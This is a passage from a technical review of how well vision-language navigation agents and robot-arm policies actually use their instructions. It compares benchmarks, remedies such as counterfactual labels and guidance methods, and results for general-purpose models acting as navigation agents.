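Comparing Uni-NaVid with FutureNav is more informative. They had almost the same number of direction-following samples from the same two benchmarks, yet the matching instruction made the correct tokens only 1% more likely in Uni-NaVid and 55% more likely in FutureNav, so the amount of such data can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that Uni-NaVid's additional tasks use short commands, such as "Follow the man in the blue t-shirt", which don't require it to keep track of its place in a long text. Another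 is that it compresses older images heavily, down to a single token per frame for the oldest ones, and may lose track of how much of the instruction it has completed. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody has varied these features separately on NavBind.

Wei and colleagues varied StreamVLN's training data but measured only navigation performance. On R2R-CE, adding the ScaleVLN clips raised success from 52.8% to 56.4%. Removing RxR from the full mixture lowered success to 47.9%, and removing the DAgger data lowered it to 50.2%. The human-written RxR instructions therefore contributed more to success than the synthetic ScaleVLN ones, even though the test was on R2R.

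Existing models would allow a better test of scale. With ScaleVLN and DAgger data added, JanusVLN's success on RxR-CE rises from 51.4% to 56.2%, and its nDTW rises from 59.1% to 62.1%. For the four-billion-parameter FutureNav, success rises from 54.5% to 60.9% and nDTW from 61.8% to 68.0%. Running NavBind on both versions of each model would show whether the larger training sets also strengthened the response to instructions. This comparison would hold each model's design fixed, though it could not separate the effect of the synthetic instructions from that of DAgger.

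### Robot arms that follow the scene

Researchers have used the same design on robot arms, where the shortcut is easier to see because each scene in the training data often has only one task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote new instructions for the scenes in LIBERO to create LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks. In some tasks, the target is an object that used to be part of the background, and in others it is one that the model never saw during fine-tuning. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the arm completed the new task, and whether it carried out the scene's original task instead.

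| Model | Success on LIBERO, with instructions (%) | Success on LIBERO, no instructions (%) | Touched the new target (%) | Completed the new task (%) | Did the original task instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

All three models score above 94% on the standard benchmark, but they carry out the old task far more often than the new one. Without instructions, they score lowest, between 3% and 10%, on the group of LIBERO tasks where the same scene has several possible goals. Lian and colleagues found the same with their own model.

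π0 also illustrates why removing the instruction can be misleading. On LIBERO's long tasks, it succeeded only 15.6% of the time without an instruction, which seems to show that it needs the text. But with a different instruction in scenes of this type, it went ahead and completed the original task 63.1% of the time. The empty instruction had probably disrupted the model and hidden its habit.

To check whether the new tasks were too difficult, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the original task. With the same new instructions, the models' average success rose from 20% to 40%, and the share of trials in which they touched the correct object rose from 39% to 64%. The models therefore had some of the necessary skill, but the arm had been going toward the familiar object instead. The remaining failures could reflect either weak grounding or a lack of skill.

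Their mitigation, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), runs the model twice at each step, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

action = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀),

where a₀ is the action without the instruction, a₁ is the action with it, and ω sets the strength. At ω = 1, the model behaves as usual. Suppose the gripper would move 3 cm to the left without the instruction, towards a familiar bowl, and 1 cm to the left with it. At ω = 1.5, the two effects cancel and it doesn't move sideways. At ω = 3, it moves 3 cm to the right. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for the π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, since larger values make the movements inaccurate.

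CAG needs no retraining if the same model supplies both actions. Used this way with π0.5, it raised success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8% and lowered the rate of doing the old task from 60.9% to 43.5%. Training a separate model on images alone to supply a₀ worked better, raising success to 21.7% and lowering the old-task rate to 36.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The researchers point out that guidance can't create a skill the model lacks. Guidance also raises the time per decision from 80 milliseconds to about 130.

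A more common way to obtain both actions is to train one model with the instruction randomly left out of some examples. Fang and colleagues found that doing this with π0.5 made the model rely much more on the shortcut. On one group of tasks, the arm touched the correct object in 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model without guidance. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect in navigation, where pretraining without text left HAMT worse at using instructions than no pretraining.

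A few demonstrations of the alternative tasks helped a great deal. In each scene on a real arm, π0.5 received 20 demonstrations of the usual task and between zero and two of each alternative. The researchers tested four alternative tasks, ten times each.

| Demonstrations per alternative task | Successes, π0.5 | Successes, π0.5 with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
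| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Adding two demonstrations of each alternative barely increases the size of the dataset, but the scene is then no longer tied to a single task, so the images no longer determine the action. The theory of shortcuts predicts the resulting gain. Better grounding doesn't explain all of it, though, because the demonstrations also teach the movement.

### Robot arms that follow the words without looking

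An agent that changes its action when the instruction changes may still not be looking for what the instruction describes. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this on LIBERO by either asking for a different object in the same scene or keeping the instruction and moving the object. They then recorded where the gripper first closed.

When the instruction changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the location of the scene's original task. This is the shortcut Fang and colleagues described. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 reacted to the new instruction, but they went to where the requested object had been during training, regardless of what was there now. When the object moved and the instruction stayed the same, five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old location. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

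Fang and colleagues had found that the π models mostly followed the scene. The choice of objects probably explains the difference. Every requested object in Zhang and colleagues' test had its own training task, but many targets in LIBERO-CF did not, so the models had no learned location to go to and followed the scene instead.

NavBind can't detect this second shortcut. A model that turns left at the word "left" without checking where the exits are would do well in the 1,504 contexts that contrast a left turn with a right turn. This is mostly harmless for plain turning commands, but it would matter for "turn at the couch" if the model had learned roughly how far people usually walk before such a turn. To test for the shortcut in navigation, researchers would have to move the couch as well as change the words. Zhu and colleagues came close to this test when they hid the objects named in instructions.

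When the researchers moved a wine bottle, π0.5 still found it. The model's attention from the bottle's name to the image followed the bottle to its new position, but the arm mostly went to the old one. They traced this to two routes by which the instruction influences the action. In one, the model's image representations take in the object's name, and the action module then reads those representations. In the other, the action module reads the instruction directly.

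By a stricter count, the unmodified model reached moved objects in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image lowered this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. When every object is in its usual place, locating it in the image and relying on its memorized position produce the same movement, so training does little to favor using the image.

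Their remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), amplifies the effect of the image route and subtracts that of the direct route at each step, without retraining. π0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on one set of tasks with moved objects and fell from 96.7% to 95.2% on the original LIBERO tasks. The researchers chose the guidance strength on 11 tasks, using some of the same starting positions as the final tests. The gain may therefore be somewhat overstated, but it is too large for this overlap to explain most of it.

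CAG amplifies the whole effect of the instruction, including the tendency to reach for the object's remembered place. Across three sets of tasks with moved objects, it lowered the share of trials in which π0.5 reached the object from 62.6% to 61.1%, while PSG raised it to 76.5%. For a can of alphabet soup, CAG cut correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, because the arm went more often to the soup's old place, which now held butter. On LIBERO-CF, where the instructions change and the objects stay put, the training-free version of CAG had a success rate of 17.9%, close to PSG's 18.2%.

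PSG works only if the model can already connect the name to the object. It had no effect for barbecue sauce, where π0.5's attention showed little preference for the right bottle. Distance also limits PSG. When objects had moved more than 30 cm, PSG increased the share of these objects that the arm reached from 24% to 50%, while pushing the arm in the object's true direction increased it to 81%.

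## Experiments that add a targeted remedy to the same data

CAG and PSG change how a trained model picks its actions. Most remedies act during training, so researchers can test them by training two copies of a model on much the same data, one with the remedy and one without.

The main families of remedies differ in what they add to training. Contrastive losses pull the internal representations of similar examples together and push dissimilar ones apart. In matching tasks, the model predicts whether an instruction fits a route. Progress losses train it to estimate how much of the route it has completed, and reconstruction losses train it to reconstruct the instruction, or some missing words, from the views along the way. Sub-instruction alignment applies similar objectives to single steps of the instruction. *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (2021),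 for example, has one contrastive loss for whole routes, one for whole instructions and one for sub-instructions. Counterfactual data add counterfactual instructions and the actions they call for. For robot arms, *LA4VLA* (2026) first trains on instructions and actions without any images, so the model can't infer the task from the scene.

Of these remedies, counterfactual data most directly change how much an agent gains by using the text to choose its moves. The extra losses train the agent to process language, but it can do that and still choose its moves out of habit.

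### Auxiliary losses with and without synthetic data

The best early comparison is in *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks* (2019), which gave the EnvDrop agent four extra tasks. The agent had to retell the instruction from the views along the route, estimate the share of steps it had completed, detect when a program had swapped in another route's instruction, and predict the angle of its next turn. The researchers trained the agent with and without these tasks, and with and without synthetic instructions for extra routes in the training buildings. The scores are for R2R.

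| Training | SR, seen | SR, unseen | SPL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 58.6 | 46.4 | 42.9 |
| Four extra tasks | 62.9 | 50.6 | 45.7 |
| Synthetic data | 64.0 | 50.3 | 46.8 |
| Both | 70.2 | 54.8 | 50.3 |

In unseen buildings, the extra tasks raised success by 4.2 points without synthetic data and 4.6 points with it. The 0.4-point difference is far too small to support the paper's claim that the extra tasks and synthetic data reinforce each other. The results do show that this amount of synthetic data didn't make the extra tasks redundant.

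We can't tell from the scores whether the agent used its instructions more. Each task alone raised success by 1.5 to 2.9 points. Predicting the turn angle helped about as much as detecting mismatched instructions, even though it requires no more language understanding than choosing the move does. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the agent more to learn from each route, whatever the task.

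Krantz and colleagues got weaker results in the continuous setting. Their stronger agent succeeded in 23% of unseen episodes with ordinary imitation learning, 21% with a progress loss, 21% with about 150,000 synthetic routes, and 24% with both. These differences are close to noise, but the progress estimates overfitted much less with the synthetic data (a validation loss of 0.47 instead of 0.67). When the agent already had synthetic data and DAgger, adding the progress loss raised success from 29% to 32%. Here, the progress loss seems to have needed the extra data to work.

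Other alignment losses have done very little. *Do Visual Imaginations Improve Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents?* (2025) gives agents generated pictures of the landmarks in an instruction. Adding a loss that ties each picture to the text raised the success rate by 0.5 points, and a contrastive version of the loss was not clearly different.

### The extra tasks in ScaleVLN and MARVAL

The large-scale experiments do not isolate the effect of data, because the agents also trained on tasks of this kind. In the ScaleVLN experiments, Wang and colleagues pretrained DUET with masked language modelling, in which the agent uses the views and the rest of the instruction to fill in missing words. They compared several combinations of pretraining tasks on the same data (R2R, PREVALENT and the HM3D part of ScaleVLN) before fine-tuning on R2R.

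| Pretraining tasks | SR, seen | SR, unseen | SPL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 66.0 | 62.6 | 51.3 |
| Missing words | 74.9 | 69.1 | 57.5 |
| Next action | 80.6 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Next action and missing words | 79.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| The same, plus hidden image regions | 81.9 | 75.8 | 66.6 |

The agent in the first row also had none of the pretraining data, so the jump from 62.6% to 74.2% combines the effects of the data and the action task. The comparison between 74.2% and 76.6% is cleaner because only the missing-word task differs. That task added 2.4 points, nearly two-thirds of the 3.7 points that DUET gained from all 2.9 million HM3D pairs. It also slightly lowered success in seen buildings, and the gap between seen and unseen buildings narrowed from 6.4 points to 2.7. Each result comes from a single training run.

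Masked language modelling only weakly trains an agent to connect words to what it sees. Zhu and colleagues' results with mismatched instructions suggest that an agent can do most of this task by knowing how instructions are usually worded, so the task may help mainly by teaching the network to process language.

Kamath and colleagues trained MARVAL on similar tasks. In pretraining, it filled in missing words (15% of the instruction), estimated its progress on a 20-step scale, and predicted the next action in two ways. The progress task continued during fine-tuning. All their dataset comparisons used these tasks, so the gains from Gibson buildings were measured on an agent already trained with progress and reconstruction losses.

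These tasks may even make noisy synthetic text useful. *Think Global, Act Local* (2022), which introduced DUET, reports that adding synthetic instructions to pretraining raised SPL on REVERIE by 1.6 points, but adding them to fine-tuning didn't help. The paper suggests that the pretraining tasks can benefit from noisy text, while learning to choose actions requires cleaner data. That can't be a general rule, since DUET later gained 2.5 points from keeping ScaleVLN's HM3D data in fine-tuning.

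### CAST: alternative instructions for existing recordings

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, changed the value of the text directly. They started with recordings of robots driving through buildings and outdoor areas, without instructions, and added both ordinary and counterfactual labels:

1. A program cuts each recording where the robot turns sharply and gives each piece one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "go forward".
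2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, writes several instructions for the whole recording and discards those that contradict the commands.
3. At each cut, Gemini proposes a different instruction that the robot could have followed from there, along with the matching command. If the robot turned right towards a hallway, the alternative might be to turn left towards a door.
4. A small policy, trained on the pieces from step 1, converts the image and the new command into eight steps of movement. These become an alternative ending for the recording.

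The small policy can do this because its commands are derived from the robot's movements. "Turn left" is always paired with a left turn, so nothing in the data would lead the policy to ignore the command.

The justification uses the same quantity as the earlier theory of shortcuts. With c for the command, o for the image, a for the action and ℓ for the instruction,

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

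The instruction's worth is therefore high when an image goes with many different commands and each instruction clearly implies one of them. If every recording goes straight on at a junction, the first term is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. If the examples are now split equally between turning left, turning right and going straight, and the instructions are clear, the bound rises to 1.10 nats.

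The final navigation set had 16,000 recordings with 65,000 ordinary instructions and 86,000 counterfactual branches. Eleven people checked 440 of the labels and judged about 60% of the ordinary ones and 70% of the counterfactual ones correct. The most common error was a wrong relation between the movement and the scene, such as a branch that would have ended in a collision.

### CAST's results in navigation

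Glossop and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. They trained one on all the labels and the other, the standard model, on only the ordinary ones. They then tested each model on a real robot with 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, running five trials per instruction.

| Instruction type | With counterfactual labels | Standard model |
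|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Move along or between things | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Position relative to something | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| Total | 68 of 135 (50%) | 23 of 135 (17%) |

The paper reports a 27% improvement, but its results for each instruction imply a gain of 33 percentage points. The model with counterfactual labels did better on 23 of the 27 instructions, so chance results on a few tasks can't explain the gain.

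According to Glossop and colleagues, the standard model largely ignored language and succeeded where avoiding collisions was nearly enough, as in "Move between the rows of chairs". But it succeeded in only one of five trials of that instruction. Ten of its 23 successes came from two other instructions, to move left and right of a pillar. It succeeded in all five trials of each, while the model with counterfactual labels succeeded in one of each. If the robot always started from the same place, a model that ignored the text would have passed the pillar on the same side each time and failed one of the two instructions. Perhaps the starting positions differed, or the standard model did follow these two commands. With a chair and a pole in place of the pillar, the standard model succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials, and the model with counterfactual labels in 11.

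The labels mattered more than the choice of network. A smaller, older type of network trained with the counterfactual labels succeeded in 44 trials, almost twice as many as the standard PaliGemma model. The researchers also had a vision-language model choose commands for the small policy as the robot drove, without further training, but that succeeded in only 26 trials.

CAST adds no images of what the robot would have seen after taking the other turn. The researchers suggest that this may be one reason the model recovered poorly from interruptions, and that its slow decision rate, four per second, may be another. When a person walked in front of the robot, its success on six hallway instructions fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night. It often avoided the person but then failed to return to its task.

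### The same method on a robot arm

For the robot arm, the researchers generated 500,000 counterfactual instructions with matching actions from 60,000 existing recordings. They tested six tasks, ten times each, with and without distractors (extra objects that make other tasks possible).

| Instruction | Standard, no distractors | Standard, distractors | Counterfactual, no distractors | Counterfactual, distractors |
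|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mushroom in the pot | 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Put the mushroom on the cloth | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Put the mushroom on the plate | 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| All six tasks (of 60) | 32 | 19 | 35 | 32 |

The paper gives the last total as 35, but the six tasks add up to 32. Without distractors, the two models performed about equally well, so the counterfactual labels hadn't simply made the arm more skilful. With distractors, the standard model succeeded 13 fewer times, while the model trained with counterfactual labels succeeded only three fewer times.

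In the three mushroom tasks with distractors present, the standard model succeeded eight times with the plate and never with the pot or the cloth. It may have had a habit of using the plate. Glossop and colleagues describe a slightly different failure, in which the arm often wavered between possible tasks. There were only ten trials per cell, and the counterfactual model's rise from three to eight successes with the pot shows how much such small samples can vary.

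Neither experiment held the amount of training data constant. The counterfactual branches more than doubled the number of labelled examples for navigation, and a fairer control would have added the same number of ordinary examples. Extra examples of turning may also have made the driving robot better at turning. The distractor results are the best evidence against these explanations, because a general improvement should also have appeared without distractors.

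### LangForce: separating habit from instruction

A remedy can also leave the dataset exactly as it is. Lian and colleagues, whose robot-arm policy did almost as well on RoboCasa without instructions as with them, designed LangForce for data in which the scene usually implies the task. It starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × [p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)],

where v is the image. The first factor is a vision-only prior, the arm's equivalent of an exploration prior. The ratio in brackets measures how much more likely the instruction becomes once the action is known.

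Suppose that 60% of routes across the landing in the example house turn right, 40% turn left, and every instruction is correct. Given only the view, the probability that the instruction is "right" is 0.6. Given the view and a right turn, it is 1, so the ratio of the second probability to the first is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Multiplying this ratio by the prior probability of a right turn, 0.6, gives 1, so the agent always turns right when instructed to. For an agent that ignores the text, the ratio is always 1, so it turns right 60% of the time regardless of the instruction. LangForce is designed to increase the logarithm of this ratio.

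To do so, it inserts 64 extra tokens, called action queries, and passes only their contents from the language model to the module that moves the arm. Each token can draw only on tokens that come before it. In one branch of the training, the queries come after the image but before the instruction, so the action module learns the vision-only prior from them. In the other, they come after both and support the full policy. The total loss is

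0.7 × (full policy's action loss) + 0.3 × (prior's action loss) − 0.1 × R,

where R compares how well the model predicts the instruction with the first branch's queries and with the image alone. The prior's action loss adjusts only the action module, so it can't teach the shared language model to rely on the scene. After training, only the full policy runs, so the robot is no slower.

R is a loose substitute for the ratio in the formula. The queries in the first branch receive only the image, so in principle they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image doesn't. If R helps, it must be by changing which features the network learns, and the derivation doesn't explain that effect.

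The targeted remedy helped in practice. Lian and colleagues trained several model versions on the same recordings of real robots and tested them on four tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulator that none of them had trained on.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 55.2 |
| Ordinary model, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9 |
| Ordinary model with action queries | 57.5 |
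| Queries and both branches, without R | 61.3 |
| Full LangForce | 66.5 |

In the second row, which serves as a control, practice in producing language barely improved the arm's performance. Such practice also strengthens the link from scene to task that the remedy is meant to weaken. The 66.5% is probably a little high, because the weights of 0.3 and 0.1 were the best of those tried on the same four tasks. With a weight of 0.3 on R, success was only 61.6%.

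LangForce also raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 96.5% to 98.4% on LIBERO. On a real arm, it picked and placed the right vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary model. With a block in a colour that had no training demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for the ordinary model.

The RoboCasa results by task leave some doubt about whether LangForce's gain came from better use of instructions. About 63% of the gain came from two groups, with 11 of the 24 tasks, in which the policy without instructions had already beaten the ordinary policy. LangForce scored only about two points above the policy without instructions in those groups. In the group where instructions had helped the ordinary policy most, by 16.5 points, LangForce added nothing. Lian and colleagues didn't report how LangForce performs on RoboCasa when given a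 different instruction for the same scene, which would have been a more direct test.

The LangForce paper reports how well each model could predict LIBERO instructions from the image, on tasks where the same scene has several possible goals. LangForce's predictions were worse, and the paper presents this as healthy uncertainty about the task. But even the ordinary model was about as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 5,000 equally likely ones. LIBERO's instructions are short and repetitive, so a model that could infer them from the scene would be much less uncertain. Neither model was close to doing that, so the comparison provides little evidence about the shortcut.

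### Whether remedies still help as data grow

To find out whether scale makes remedies unnecessary, researchers would have to train the same agent on small and very large datasets, with and without a remedy, and then test how it responds to changed instructions. No published navigation study appears to have done this with millions of synthetic pairs. The two early studies of auxiliary losses come closest, but each compared only two dataset sizes and measured only navigation performance. *ScaleVLN* compared pretraining tasks at only one dataset size.

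In Fang and colleagues' experiment with robot arms, CAG still helped after two demonstrations of each alternative task had already made the model much better, but two demonstrations per task make a very small dataset.

*Point What You Mean* (2025) varied the data more widely. As the training objects became more varied, a text-only version of π0.5 improved little at picking up new objects, while a version that also received an image with a box around the target kept improving. However, the box identifies the target, so the second model doesn't have to work it out from the text. In a separate, more relevant test, a model trained on a mixture of examples with and without boxes followed text-only descriptions of positions better than one trained on text alone. The paper doesn't show how this advantage changes with more data.

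Comparisons between whole systems can't isolate the effect of training data either. *GroundingVLN* (2026), for instance, trained on only 188,000 decision steps, but it differs from larger systems in much more than its data.

In theory, the answer should depend on the type of remedy. An auxiliary loss probably lowers what Marty and colleagues treat as the penalty for learning to use the text. With the earlier illustrative penalty of 90,000 nats, and forks where 90% of routes take the same exit, an agent would need about 230,000 forks to start using the text. Halving the penalty would reduce this to about 115,000, but an agent trained on a million forks would use the text either way.

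Counterfactual labels instead make the instruction more useful. If every route in the data leaves a fork by the same exit, the agent can predict the exit without reading the instruction. More of the same data or an easier way to learn language gives the agent no incentive to use the text there. Adding a single counterfactual branch through another exit creates that incentive, because the agent then needs the instruction to tell which exit to take.

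## Comparisons with agents that use little or no navigation data

Some recent agents trained on only about 20,000 routes, or on none, match or beat systems trained on millions of navigation samples. These results suggest that large synthetic datasets may be unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence than experiments that change one thing at a time, because the agents also differ in their cameras, pretrained models and the programs that move them.

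### How GroundingVLN works

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model, to tie its reasoning to places in the image in *GroundingVLN*. The model first splits the instruction into subtasks. At each decision, it writes what it has done, what it sees, its progress on the current subtask and what comes next. It gives image coordinates for any object it cites as evidence. It then chooses to move, turn or stop. If it chooses to move, it also picks a point on the floor, called a pixel goal, and a conventional planner uses depth measurements to find a clear path there.

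Each pixel goal in the training data is the furthest visible point on the reference route that still belongs to the current subtask, so the goal depends on how much of the instruction the agent has completed. In the example house, the goal would stay on the stairs until the agent had finished climbing, even if the bathroom was already in view.

The 188,000 training samples come from 21,000 R2R and RxR routes, or about nine decisions per route. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the reasoning, as Gemini wrote the labels for CAST. A program extracted the actions and pixel goals from the routes. Li and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to 16,000 of the samples. For a move, half of the basic reward depends on where the pixel goal lies in the room, and the rest depends on the action and the subtask. Marking the right objects adds only a small bonus.

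GroundingVLN succeeds in 69.9% of R2R-CE episodes and 75.1% of RxR-CE episodes. The strongest other system in the paper's comparison, ABot-N0, scores 66.4% and 69.3%. ABot-N0 trained on 16.9 million trajectories from five kinds of navigation task, plus 5.0 million reasoning samples. GroundingVLN's 188,000 samples are 0.9% of that total, but the percentage mixes single decisions with whole trajectories. GroundingVLN used about 0.1% as many routes as ABot-N0, although only some of ABot-N0's routes involve following directions. The unit can change such totals a hundredfold. For example, *GlanceNav* (2026) counts the R2R-CE and English RxR-CE training sets as either 30,815 episodes or 3.13 million actions.

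The paper's comparison leaves out Qwen-RobotNav, another model trained on large amounts of navigation data. *EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its four-billion-parameter version at 69.5% on R2R-CE and 75.2% on RxR-CE, and its eight-billion-parameter version at 72.1% and 76.5%. GroundingVLN therefore only matches the best large-scale system of its size, though that is still impressive with so few routes.

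Two other results suggest that GroundingVLN uses its instructions. Its nDTW on RxR-CE is 75.3%, at least five points above DualVLN's and LightNav-0's, so it stays closer to the described routes. After training only on R2R, it still succeeded in 59.9% of RxR-CE episodes, compared with 39.8% for the next-best agent, AwareVLN. Habits learned from R2R's shortest paths should help less on RxR's indirect routes. But Li and colleagues don't report nDTW for this test, so GroundingVLN may have reached some goals by a different route from the one described.

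### Grounding, the planner and the pretrained model

Li and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system and tested each version on R2R-CE:

| Version | SR | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.9 | 64.1 |
| No subtasks | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Reward based on distance in the image | 66.2 | 60.7 |
| No object coordinates in the reasoning | 66.1 | 62.8 |
| Coordinates that don't track objects between views | 62.2 | 58.1 |
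| No reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Full system with realistic depth errors | 65.5 | 59.7 |

Object coordinates add 3.8 points, and without them the agent performs about as well as ABot-N0. If object tracking fails, the agent does worse than with no coordinates, probably because the model learns to rely on incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning adds the most, 12.7 points, but it trains the choice of action and the decision to stop as well as grounding, so not all of that gain can be attributed to grounding.

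None of these versions replaces the planner, the pixel goals or the pretrained model. The closest test of the planner is a version of DualVLN that uses the simulator's path planner to reach its pixel goals. It scores 60.9% on R2R-CE and 63.5% on RxR-CE, so an ideal planner alone does not explain GroundingVLN's lead.

The planner and the wider view probably still matter a lot. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen3.5-4B model, without any navigation training, on 100 R2R-CE episodes. It succeeded in 5% when it had one forward view and chose every step and turn itself, and in 43% when it had four views and chose among reachable positions that a trained network proposed. GroundingVLN has similar advantages, with three views and a planner. It scored 57.2% before reinforcement learning, so the interface may contribute more to its result than its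 training on grounded reasoning does.

*MemVLN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a four-billion-parameter language model, with one camera and no depth sensor or planner. Its navigation training uses only R2R and RxR routes, and it scores 55.0% on R2R-CE. StreamVLN and JanusVLN score 45.6% and 52.8% when trained only on those two benchmarks. Success ranges from 45.6% to 69.9% among agents trained on roughly the same routes, which is good evidence that the supply of routes isn't the only limit on success. The range doesn't show which of GroundingVLN's other differences matters most.

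### General-purpose models without navigation training

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used fourteen off-the-shelf general-purpose models. Each model had two tools. One returned a picture from a forward-facing camera, and the other carried out a list of up to 50 actions, each a 0.25-metre step, a 15-degree turn or a stop. The models had no map, depth or position estimate, and the tools did not report collisions. Each model could use up to 500 actions per episode and decided when to look, move and stop.

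The table shows some of the models. The R2R-CE success rates are averages over three runs on the same 100 episodes, and the RxR-CE rates come from one run on 100 episodes. Time and cost are averages per R2R-CE episode.

| Model | R2R-CE SR | RxR-CE SR | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 79 | 202 s | $0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 74 | 108 s | $0.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 89 | 193 s | $0.90 |
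| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.0 | 83 | 141 s | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7 | 67 | 332 s | $1.27 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56.3 | 43 | 1,064 s | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 42 | 170 s | $1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.0 | 29 | 278 s | $0.06 |
| One human tester | 94 | 83 | – | – |

The best models scored higher than Qwen-RobotNav on both benchmarks. They also did well on the study's four other benchmarks, with top scores of 81%, 91% and 69% on three tests of finding a named object and 81% on questions about a building.

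With 100 episodes, a score of 83% is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to 89%. The three runs don't reduce this uncertainty much because they repeat the same episodes. The R2R-CE episodes don't seem unusually easy. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) lists results for two trained agents on both this set and all 1,839 validation episodes. ETPNav scores 58% on this set and 57% on the full set, and BEVBert scores 60% and 59%. There is no such check for the RxR-CE episodes, which Zhou and colleagues selected themselves.

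GroundingVLN is faster, taking 37 seconds per episode on a single consumer graphics card. But general-purpose models are improving quickly. With the same navigation tools, Opus 5.5's success rate was almost 12 points higher than Opus 5's, and its average cost was more than 80% lower.

### Where these agents fail

Zhou and colleagues had a separate copy of Opus 5.5 classify the model's 18 failures in one R2R-CE run, and no human checked the classifications. The agent chose the wrong object or exit in seven episodes, stopped in the wrong place in five, and searched too widely in four. In the other two, the simulated building blocked its way. The correct option had been in view in 14 of the 18 episodes.

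Most of these failures don't look like the shortcut of ignoring language. In one, the agent used the instruction but mistook the first glass display case it saw for the glass information panels mentioned there. Another is closer to the shortcut. After reaching a dead end, the agent dropped an instructed left turn and took a conspicuous doorway on the right.

The researchers also ran 31 trials on a four-legged robot with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. The model succeeded in all four trials with a conditional instruction. In one, the robot had to go to a purple mouse pad if 1+1 is 3, and to some yellow tape otherwise, and it went to the tape. Both targets were in the room, so the scene alone didn't determine where to go. This is some of the most direct evidence that such an agent uses its instructions, though it comes from only four trials.

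The robot completed only three of six multi-stage instructions and neither of two counting tasks. Told to turn right after passing two pillars, it lost count and turned after the third. In the other counting task, it kept recounting the same stools until someone stopped it. In a failed multi-stage trial, it turned around and mistook a monitor cart for the robot arm it was looking for. Zhou and colleagues attribute such errors to the robot's difficulty remembering what it has already seen as it moves. They designed the tasks by hand, so these results don't estimate a general success rate.

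*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also reports low scores on multi-stage tasks, in a larger test where GPT-6 Astra had to reach two to four goals in order. It reached 55% of the individual goals but completed 21% of the 114 sequences. If the goals were independent, an agent with a 55% chance at each would reach three in a row 16% of the time. Failures on single goals could therefore explain the low completion rate, without any special difficulty in following a sequence.

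### One model in several systems

GPT-6 Astra's R2R-CE score depends heavily on the system around the model. The four larger tests below use the same 100 episodes, and Dai and colleagues used 50 of those episodes.

| System | Who decides what happens next | Episodes | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Fixed program | 50 | 52.0 |
| SmartWay | Fixed program | 100 | 59 |
| O2C-Nav | Fixed program | 100 | 72 |
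| Zhou and colleagues | Model | 100 | 75.7 |
| EmbodiedBrain | Model, with a map and memory | 100 | 81.0 |

Dai and colleagues allowed only 100 actions per episode, though an average route takes about 56, and 29 of their 50 episodes ended at that limit. Their 52% success rate includes eight episodes in which the agent happened to be near the goal when it ran out of actions. Zhou and colleagues would have counted those eight as failures. The agent reached the goal and deliberately stopped there in only 36% of episodes.

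EmbodiedBrain's lead over the minimal interface is within sampling error. EmbodiedBrain also scores 81% on 100 English RxR-CE episodes, which were chosen separately from Zhou and colleagues' set.

The highest scores come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, in which the model practised in the training buildings and wrote notes to use later. It then succeeded in 80% of R2R-CE episodes and 82% of RxR-CE episodes, or 88% and 90% when allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. The system uses navigation data to write its notes, but does not update the model's weights.

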